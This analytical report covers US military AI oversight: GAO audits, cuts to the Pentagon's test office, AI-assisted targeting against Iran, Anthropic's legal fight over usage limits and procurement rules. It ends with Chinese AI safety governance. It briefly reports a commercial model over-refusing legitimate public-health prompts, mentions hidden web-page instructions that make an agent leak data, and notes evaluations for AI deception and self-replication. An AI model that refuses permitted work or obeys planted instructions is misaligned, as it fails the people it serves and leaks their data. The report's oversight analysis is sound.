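GAO's audit, published on 14 October 2026, is the best public look at whether the Pentagon follows its own AI policy. The auditors asked ten parts of the department, including the armed services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The department had reported 378 such projects by February 2026. Officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

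Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Nine of the ten organisations had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

Six respondents said they had identified risks in using their system in the field, and four said they had not. The four may deserve more attention than the six, although the press treated the six as the worrying group. Every system for picking out targets or summarising intelligence has some operational risk, so a team that has found none may not have looked very hard.

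These answers can show that gaps exist, but not how common they are. Officials have little reason to invent failings in their own projects, so the four admissions about requirements are fairly believable. The favourable answers are weaker evidence, because GAO's published findings do not include test results that would confirm them. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. GAO also warns against generalising. Some projects were at an early stage, when "don't know" is a fair answer to a question about monitoring.

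The survey ran from June to August 2025, months before Hegseth's memo, although GAO updated its case summaries until March 2026. The survey therefore shows the conditions in which the push for speed began, but shows little of what the memo changed.

The audit also examined the offices that are supposed to help. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan. The Responsible AI Division had permission to employ ten people but had only three in February. Officials did not expect to fill the other posts while the office was being reorganised under its new chief. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, adds that the division began to build clearer testing processes in the spring and then lost staff to a buyout scheme and an order to return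 to the office.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where parts of the department are meant to solve problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The gap began before Hegseth took office in January 2025, and officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organisations told GAO that they had difficulties during the gap that other members could have helped with. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the audit, the Air Force struggled to get other services' practices while building its own oversight structure. The Marine Corps said that the department's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified networks, where many of the riskiest systems run.

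GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter, which it still lacked after resuming its meetings, and act on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. In a separate review, GAO found that the Pentagon did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which testing terms to put in a contract. One office can therefore repeat a mistake that another has already made.

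### A smaller test office

The Responsible AI Division gives advice, but the operational test office has more power because by law it judges whether tests of major weapons are adequate. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any function the law did not require. In June 2026 GAO published the following count of authorised civilian posts.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
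|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press reports on the same review put the starting figure at 126 authorised posts, so the cut was at least two thirds. The office later regained 15 posts, ten of which went to space and cyber. None of the units is devoted to AI. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation also abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

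The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Part of that fall is harmless, because some programmes had finished their tests or ended, and the office merged others on its list. For the rest, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and outsiders can't easily judge whether it was right. Even with the shorter list, the office has nearly four programmes for each civilian post, up from about three before the cuts. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to oversee, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

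Fast-track programmes are a particular gap in oversight. The "middle tier" of acquisition lets the armed services skip many of the usual steps, and in February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier programmes. Its staff feared that the services could use the middle tier to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to extend its oversight of these programmes.

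The official case for the cuts is that the office had grown beyond its legal duties and was slowing everyone down. Hegseth's order, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. Civilian salaries can account for only a small part of that, so most of the saving must come from contracts and other activities. GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025. He meant that the Pentagon should risk more failed purchases so that troops are less often left without equipment. But cutting tests can raise both kinds of risk, because troops may receive weapons with undetected faults.

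In its annual report, DOT&E supports Hegseth's reforms but is cautious about the cuts. It states in the chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* that it needs expertise in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also plans to study the gaps that recent staff reductions have left across the Pentagon's testing workforce. For autonomous systems, it wants credible simulated test ranges that include the real hardware and software.

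DOT&E's results for weapons in general are mixed. In fiscal 2025 it found four of the 11 systems it could assess (36%) to be effective in operation, against 53% over the previous nine years. With so few systems, a result that low would occur by chance about one year in five. It is more telling that the office lacked the data for a full judgement in ten of 28 evaluations, because the systems were in early testing or early fielding. But the share of tests it considered adequate was about the same as in earlier years. Most of these tests began before the cuts, so later reports will be a better guide to the effect of the cuts.

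### AI in the war with Iran

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began seven weeks after Hegseth signed his memo. According to War on the Rocks, Central Command used Claude and Maven to pick the first day's thousand or so targets, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Its opening pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Those numbers show that AI-assisted targeting produces a great many targets, but not how many were right, and the Pentagon has not published an error count. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with Maven, or one every 3.6 seconds. If a hundred officers shared the work, each would have six minutes per decision, which is enough to read a summary but rarely enough to find out that a database entry is ten years old.

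The strike on the school in Minab is the gravest documented harm. The push for speed may have contributed to it through cuts to the civilian-harm team and faster preparation of target lists, but the database error and Maven itself both predated the January memo. The evidence supports the conclusion that haste and thin staffing removed a chance to catch the error, but it does not show that the 30-day rule or the Barrier Removal Board played any part.

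The other known failures are poor results measured for the Air Force targeting tool in 2021 and for Maven in figures from 2024. No published casualties are linked to either. Both predate the present leadership, and the Pentagon has released no newer figures.

The danger from the smaller test office is so far an inference. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but Military Times notes that the auditors did not confirm any such case. That is limited reassurance, because an office with fewer testers will also confirm fewer failures. But the cuts cannot yet be said to have caused deaths or accidents.

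The push has also fallen behind its own timetable. Hegseth wanted the seven pace-setting projects to give initial demonstrations within six months, by 9 July. A commentary in War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon missed the deadline and has said nothing about the projects' status. The commentary argues for more money and staff for testing, which may have shaped its account, but the delay does suggest that testing rules were not the only thing holding the projects back. It lists shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and evaluation tools, along with slow security approval. A board that waives requirements can help only with the slow approval.

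The Pentagon is preparing to give AI a larger part in targeting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a doctrine that the military approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a human now starts each action. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be consistent with the doctrine, since the new passage concerns future systems. When AI initiates a strike, the person monitoring it has to notice an error and intervene in time, whereas a strike that needs human approval does not happen unless someone approves it. Tests of the current arrangement would therefore be of little use in judging how well the later one works.

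### Does testing cost speed?

The strongest argument for speed, for example in defence against drones, is that delay also kills people. In September 2026 Hegseth told the department to speed up approval of counter-drone systems and to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Under his instructions, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials can give temporary approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Troops under drone attack have good reason to prefer an imperfect defence now to a better one next year, and most of these changes remove duplicate paperwork rather than tests.

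A similar argument applies to language models. If this month's model makes half as many mistakes as last month's, using the old one for another month while the new one is tested causes avoidable errors. Whether testing is worth the wait depends on how often a new version is worse, how long the test takes and how many bad versions it catches.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and the current version is wrong 4% of the time. A new version has a nine in ten chance of cutting the error rate to 2%, and a one in ten chance of having a hidden fault that raises it to 10%. A test catches nine out of ten faulty versions, and when it catches one, the unit keeps the old version. The table gives the average number of wrong recommendations over 30 days.

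| Choice | Wrong recommendations in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Keep the old version | 1,200 |
| Field the new version at once | 840 |
| Test for 5 days, then decide | 765 |
| Test for 15 days, then decide | 939 |

With these invented numbers, Hegseth is right that fielding a new version at once is better than keeping the old one. A short test is better than either, but a long one is worse than none, with the break-even point at just over nine days. If only one new version in a hundred were faulty, a test would have to take less than a day to be worthwhile. The calculation counts every error equally, which suits office work better than targeting. If the hidden fault makes the system mistake schools for barracks, a commander should accept many extra days with the old version to avoid that.

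The dispute is partly about facts that nobody has published, above all how often updates make a military system worse. It also depends on whether the Pentagon can build a quick, good test. An automated test harness like the one it sought under Mystic Depot might be its most useful purchase for making the 30-day rule safe.

There is also evidence that early testing saves time. GAO's December 2025 comparison with leading companies suggested this, and the operational test office (DOT&E) agrees. Its annual report proposes largely merging the separate rounds of testing by contractors, developers and operational testers, so that engineers find faults when they are "significantly cheaper and easier" to fix. An early trial with a few users would often expose the faults DOT&E commonly reports, such as immature software, poor reliability and inadequate manuals. Finding them early would shorten a programme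 because the team would not have to redesign a nearly finished product.

Testing also matters for trust, because a commander who doesn't know when a system fails will either rely on it too much or ignore it. A system that commanders ignore is not really in use, however quickly it was delivered. GAO links responsible practice to faster adoption for much the same reason, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

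This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes mostly from ships, aircraft and commercial products, and from the experience of testers, who naturally think testing useful. Nobody seems to have compared two similar military AI projects, one with early testing and one without, to see which reached its users first. Still, the evidence for early testing is stronger than the evidence that testing itself is the obstacle. The long delays on record come mainly from security authorisations and from programmes that involve testers too late.

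### What pulls the other way

The administration has also called for some scrutiny of AI. Presidential Memorandum 11 makes "assurance", meaning evidence that AI is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, and calls for standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts. War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum assigns no office or money to this work, while keeping the one-month timetable for new models.

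The rules on AI-written software are more concrete. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, approved them on 31 August 2026, and they took effect eight days later. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input and review and test it about as rigorously as code written by a person. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, so that investigators can later trace a fault. Davies introduced these checks while also calling AI a "force multiplier" for speed.

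Her rules require a human to review safety-critical code that an AI proposes, yet doctrine did not require anyone to vet the intelligence behind the target that Maven proposed in Minab. The coding rules show that the Pentagon can require checks on AI output when it wants to, even during a push for speed. It is not yet clear whether developers under pressure will read the code carefully or merely approve it.

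Congress has also acted, through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1533 creates the team that is to write a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models. Section 1535 sets up a steering committee to consider the adoption and control of much more advanced AI, including systems that might match human abilities across most tasks. Because these duties are in a statute, the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive them, which makes them more secure than the tenets. But the framework is not due until June 2027, nearly a year and a half after Hegseth's memo, and until then there is no common standard for judging models. Legislators want speed as well, since they also wrote into law continuous security authorisation and rules that let one service accept another's approval.

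Some members of Congress now want more oversight. In a letter of 21 September 2026, three Democratic senators complained that agencies had put the adoption of AI and "experimentation" ahead of governance. A Senate committee has approved draft rules on autonomous weapons and military AI for the next defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the House committee's version is sparer and would leave more to the Pentagon, and describes the final passage of the Senate's rules as uncertain.

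## Who decides the safeguards in a commercial model that a government uses?

Congress and the Pentagon write rules for the people who use military AI, but the companies that train the models set limits too. If an officer asks a language model to rank fifty buildings as targets, the model may decline because its developer trained it to, or a filter may block the question or the answer. The developer's usage policy may forbid the request, the company that built the surrounding software may have switched the feature off, or an order may require a second officer to check the list. Different people control these limits, and on a classified network few of them can see what the others have done.

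### Five places to put a limit

The best public account of how these safeguards are decided is a court ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It describes, mostly from facts that neither side disputed, how Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon. National security users have had their own version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The first three rows of the table follow the ruling, and the last two describe military systems more generally.

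| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see a change on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer, by training a new model | Government testers, but only through the model's answers |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Whoever runs the installed system | The operator, but not the developer |
| Usage policy | The developer and the customer, by agreement | Both can read the text; only the customer can see whether people follow it |
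| Integrator's settings | The company that builds the system, and the office that runs it | Those two; the developer only if they tell it |
| Military orders and law | Commanders, the defence secretary, the president, Congress | Anyone can read a statute; only cleared people can read a classified order |

Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. To change what Claude refuses, the company has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving. Anthropic does not supervise those tests.

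Testers can easily miss a rare refusal. If a new version wrongly declines one request in a thousand, a test with 300 prompts has a 74% chance of missing the problem. With 5,000 prompts the chance falls below 1%, if the prompts resemble the requests that cause the refusal.

The commercial version of Claude has filters that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is purely contractual, so Anthropic would learn of a breach only if somebody reported it.

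The government's main example of an unwanted refusal involves the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. In 2025 it declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

Integrators can add limits or loosen them. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget director, lists standing instructions to the model, filters and extra training among the controls that a company other than the developer may apply. An agency that buys through an integrator may struggle to find out how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not know what the integrator has done to it.

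### Two limits and an ultimatum

Anthropic's restrictions did not at first worry the Pentagon. The company was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, which its ordinary policy restricted.

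In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses", even those that Anthropic's usage policy prohibited. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it wanted one.

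Hegseth's January 2026 strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because a government would not normally force a company to supply something it thought too dangerous to buy.

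Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, although the Pentagon could keep using Claude for six months. The war with Iran began the following day, and Central Command used Claude to help pick targets. Neither of Anthropic's limits, as the court describes them, covers ranking targets for an officer to approve, so keeping both would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab.

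The formal case for the designation came afterwards, in a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March. Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract, though Pentagon regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, and that morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

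### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. The California case concerns Section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Washington case concerns Section 4713, which covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it.

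In March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures while the case went on. Its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* described the underlying dispute as an important public debate. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had applied Section 3252 more broadly than its meaning allows. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott Anthropic.

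The government's explanation had changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After the company showed it lacked the access to do this, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt a future version. Lin found nothing in the record to support this, and noted that agencies had been working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, since April. She left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and choose another vendor.

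The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of Section 4713. In April it declined to suspend the designation, after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

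Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training the model not to perform certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had removed Claude because of the contract dispute and had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that the phrase covers only deceptive or subversive acts.

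The majority's reasoning could affect many other companies. The judges relied on restrictions trained into the model rather than the two written limits in Anthropic's policy, and all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review points out that the government could also designate a software company for being able to push updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. A vendor with ordinary safeguards now depends on the department choosing not to use this power.

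Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The appeals court's ruling does not bar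 Claude from the rest of the federal government.

### What other vendors accepted

On 1 May 2026 the number of frontier vendors with Pentagon authorisation rose from one to eight. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Since his January strategy requires "any lawful use" in every AI services contract, the newer vendors have presumably accepted some form of that clause. But full contracts for classified work are rarely public, and a company could agree to the clause while keeping its own technical safeguards.

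OpenAI may have done something like this. It announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that the government later put into the court record, Amodei described a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just gained from his company's loss, so his verdict is weak evidence. The layer's value depends on who runs it. OpenAI has a control that Anthropic lacked in Claude Gov if it operates live filters and can see what they block. If the Pentagon can switch the filters off without OpenAI knowing, OpenAI has little more than the Pentagon's promise to leave them on.

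The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief in which OpenAI and Google employees, signing in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic.

Having more vendors also weakens the limits any one company sets. When only one frontier developer works on classified networks, the department loses time and capability if that developer refuses. With eight, the department can switch to whichever company asks for the fewest restrictions.

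### Should the state or the vendor decide?

The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but nobody elected Amodei. He agreed in his public statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Officers would also have to remember which model they could use for which task if each of eight vendors wrote its own rules of war.

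This argument depends on somebody inside the state enforcing the law. In practice the department's own lawyers usually decide whether a use is lawful, often in secret. The directive on autonomous weapons is only department policy. If Hegseth relaxed it, a vendor that had agreed to "any lawful use" could not object under its contract to the newly permitted uses. The internal offices that might object have lost staff. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the January strategy, argues that retirements and buyouts have also reduced the purchasing staff who are supposed to use the discretion Hegseth gave them.

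The Pentagon also argues that a refusal in combat can get people killed. This is a good argument against unexpected refusals from a trained model or a live filter, but a much weaker one against a usage policy, which cannot stop Claude from answering. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If he is right, that arrangement would have been unworkable in combat. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operational decisions.

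The fear of hidden refusals is still reasonable. According to an early analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, Claude did raise some concerns about the vendor's reliability. But Lin noted the government's concession that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Commanders can reduce the danger with any vendor by testing for refusals and keeping a second company's model ready.

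On autonomous weapons, Anthropic claimed to know where its model fails. A developer that has trained and tested a model probably understands its weak points better than a new customer does. But Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, so it knows much less about how Claude performs inside a system like Maven. The Pentagon could find out through operational testing, but its manual for such tests, as issued, leaves out generative AI. On present evidence, neither side could show how often a weapon run by Claude would make a fatal mistake. A contract could allow this use only if an independent test confirmed that failures stayed within an agreed limit.

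No test could settle whether a government should use a model for surveillance. An agency might, for example, lawfully hold phone-location records, public posts and travel bookings. Analysts have time to combine them for only a few suspects, but a model could do it for millions of people. The result might be accurate and lawful even though no legislature had considered such a use. Anthropic's answer was to prohibit it by contract until the law addressed it. But this lets a company set the limits and change them whenever it likes, as Anthropic did when it gave up most of its restrictions in the talks.

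Supporters of vendor limits also say that a contract may be the only outside check on a secret programme. The staff cuts make this argument somewhat stronger. But the company cannot see a breach, so the check works only if an official or an integrator is willing to report one. The argument therefore depends on some honest oversight inside the state, as the Pentagon's does. A contract is perhaps more useful before the system is in use, because a government that wants a limit removed has to ask the company. In this case the request led to a lawsuit, and the public learned what the Pentagon had wanted.

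Congress is better placed than the department or a vendor to set a limit on surveillance, because it is elected and can bind the department and every vendor. Until it does, a vendor's limit is a reasonable but weak stopgap.

### The "unbiased AI" templates

While the department was fighting Anthropic's restrictions, it was preparing its own requirements for how models answer. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, sent purchasing officials three templates: a form for choosing what information to demand, standard wording for requests to vendors, and contract clauses (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The templates implement President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" and the budget office's December 2025 memo.

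The policy has two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a language model should answer factual questions truthfully and indicate when the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means that a developer should not deliberately build partisan judgements into the model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Officials may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase, but they must apply the principles.

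The budget office's memo requires every vendor to supply at least its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model or system works, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency that wants more can ask about training, standing instructions, the kinds of output that safety filters block, and the methods and results of bias tests. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad, and whether the developer changed the model to satisfy a foreign government's rules. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

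The Pentagon's version gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk. The templates also cover subcontractors. Compliance is a "material" term of the contract, so the department can act against a vendor that refuses to correct a problem. Under the budget office's memo, this can include ending the contract for default.

Some of this information would help safety testers. An official who knows which filters an integrator has added can test the system with and without them, and a model that indicates uncertainty is safer than one that presents guesses as fact. But the memo does not set an acceptable error rate or require a trial with military users. The benchmark scores come from the vendor and describe only the model. A model with complete documentation and no political bias could still recommend the wrong target.

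The complaints procedure has a similar weakness, because somebody must first notice that an answer is wrong. It is also slow, since a system that made 1,000 recommendations a day would make about 21,000 more in the three weeks a vendor has to respond. The law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the budget office's memo does not prohibit any particular model. The memo requires information about how developers build, train and modify their models, all of which an official can collect without running a trial.

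Critics also worry about how officials will judge neutrality. The privacy group EPIC and its partners objected to a similar draft from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, which would let the government test models against its own benchmarks. They argue that the neutrality standard is undefined, so an administration could push developers towards its own politics by threatening to terminate their contracts. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports a concern that officials could apply the Pentagon guidance's broad wording unevenly and that smaller companies might decide not to bid.

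It is unclear how far the templates apply to systems where a wrong answer could kill someone. The budget office's memo exempts national security systems, which include intelligence and command-and-control software, and only encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. The Vanguard USA points out that the reporting on the Pentagon's guidance does not explain how the guidance treats such systems. If the Pentagon's guidance has the same exemption, the department could have a firmer right to question a vendor about the filters in an office chatbot than about those in a model that ranks targets.

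## What is known about safety practice in China's state-backed programmes?

The public record on American military AI comes largely from auditors, judges, members of Congress and a company that sued the government. China has no comparable record. Chinese institutions publish a good deal about civilian AI, including test results for named models, but the most informative documents on military AI are the army's procurement requests. These two kinds of evidence cover different things, so neither can fill the gaps in the other.

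The state is involved in much of the civilian industry too. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own models with government support. The developer DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of observations from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Local governments also want shares in AI start-ups, though firms that hope to sell abroad often resist.

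### Who writes the rules and who runs the tests

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers the Cyberspace Administration of China the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It oversees TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and CNCERT, which handles computer emergencies. In September 2025 these two bodies released version 2.0 of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding but may preview later standards. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, according to the newsletter of Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety in China.

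TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Zhou Bowen, who chairs the group and leads its drafting of standards, also directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds models. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", but the six priorities TC260 published days later were more practical. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, they include the safety of AI agents, guardrails, data protection and chatbots that imitate people. None of the six mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, in which a system acts outside human control and people cannot easily stop it.

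The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests models that companies submit. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions. These institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). That July, it hosted the Shanghai conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event.

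| Body | Role in testing | Known power to stop a release on safety grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Oversees security assessments of generative AI | Yes, for services offered to the public |
| TC260 | Writes standards and test methods | None of its own |
| CAICT | Tests models whose makers register | None |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests Chinese and foreign models, and builds its own | None |
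| CnAISDA | Brings laboratories and institutes together | None |

Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest technical team of the five. But Triolo found little public evidence that it can demand a company's unreleased model, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

### What the compulsory tests measure

The main compulsory checks come from the interim measures on generative AI that China adopted in 2023. According to Kristy Loke, another contributor to the conference collection, they focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive output. Most governments would want a chatbot to refuse some of this material. But the checks test what a model will write rather than what it can do, so a model could pass them and still be good at breaking into computers. A harmless model could also fail for writing political satire.

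Rules on dangerous capabilities are much more limited. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (Ding, 2026), citing an interview with the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan, reports that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and mainly depend on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". A recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but gives developers no new binding duties (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #23*). TC260's September 2025 guidelines for AI emergencies set out how to grade and respond to incidents but do not explicitly address frontier risks.

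The 2023 measures also apply only to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a model that a ministry or an army unit runs for its own staff. This is a large gap for state-backed programmes, though other rules, including secret ones, may partly fill it.

The authorities can move quickly when a risk is immediate. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's computer and accounts, spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 then drafted a guide to using the agent safely, from installation to removal. Its later 90-page study of agents identifies 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of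 tools, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. All of this is guidance for users and companies and does not require developers to pass a test before release.

### CAICT's voluntary assessments

For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. Version 2.0 of its benchmark, released in February, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to older tests of content and resistance to attack. But the categories CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of that list, and Concordia AI could not tell when the rest would follow.

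The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is roughly what one would expect, since the industry's compulsory tests concentrate on content.

In July 2025 CAICT published safety ratings for 15 models that write software: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. CAICT usually withholds the names of the models behind particular results. This probably makes companies more willing to take part, but a ministry choosing a coding model can't tell from the published results which ones to avoid. In another case, CAICT reported that attacks designed to draw out harmful content raised one model's rate of such output by 200%. Without the starting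 rate, readers can't tell whether it rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

### What Shanghai AI Laboratory found

Shanghai AI Laboratory names the models it tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 Chinese and American models available by the end of January 2026. It examines cyberattack, manipulation, deception, self-replication and AI that modifies itself or does AI research.

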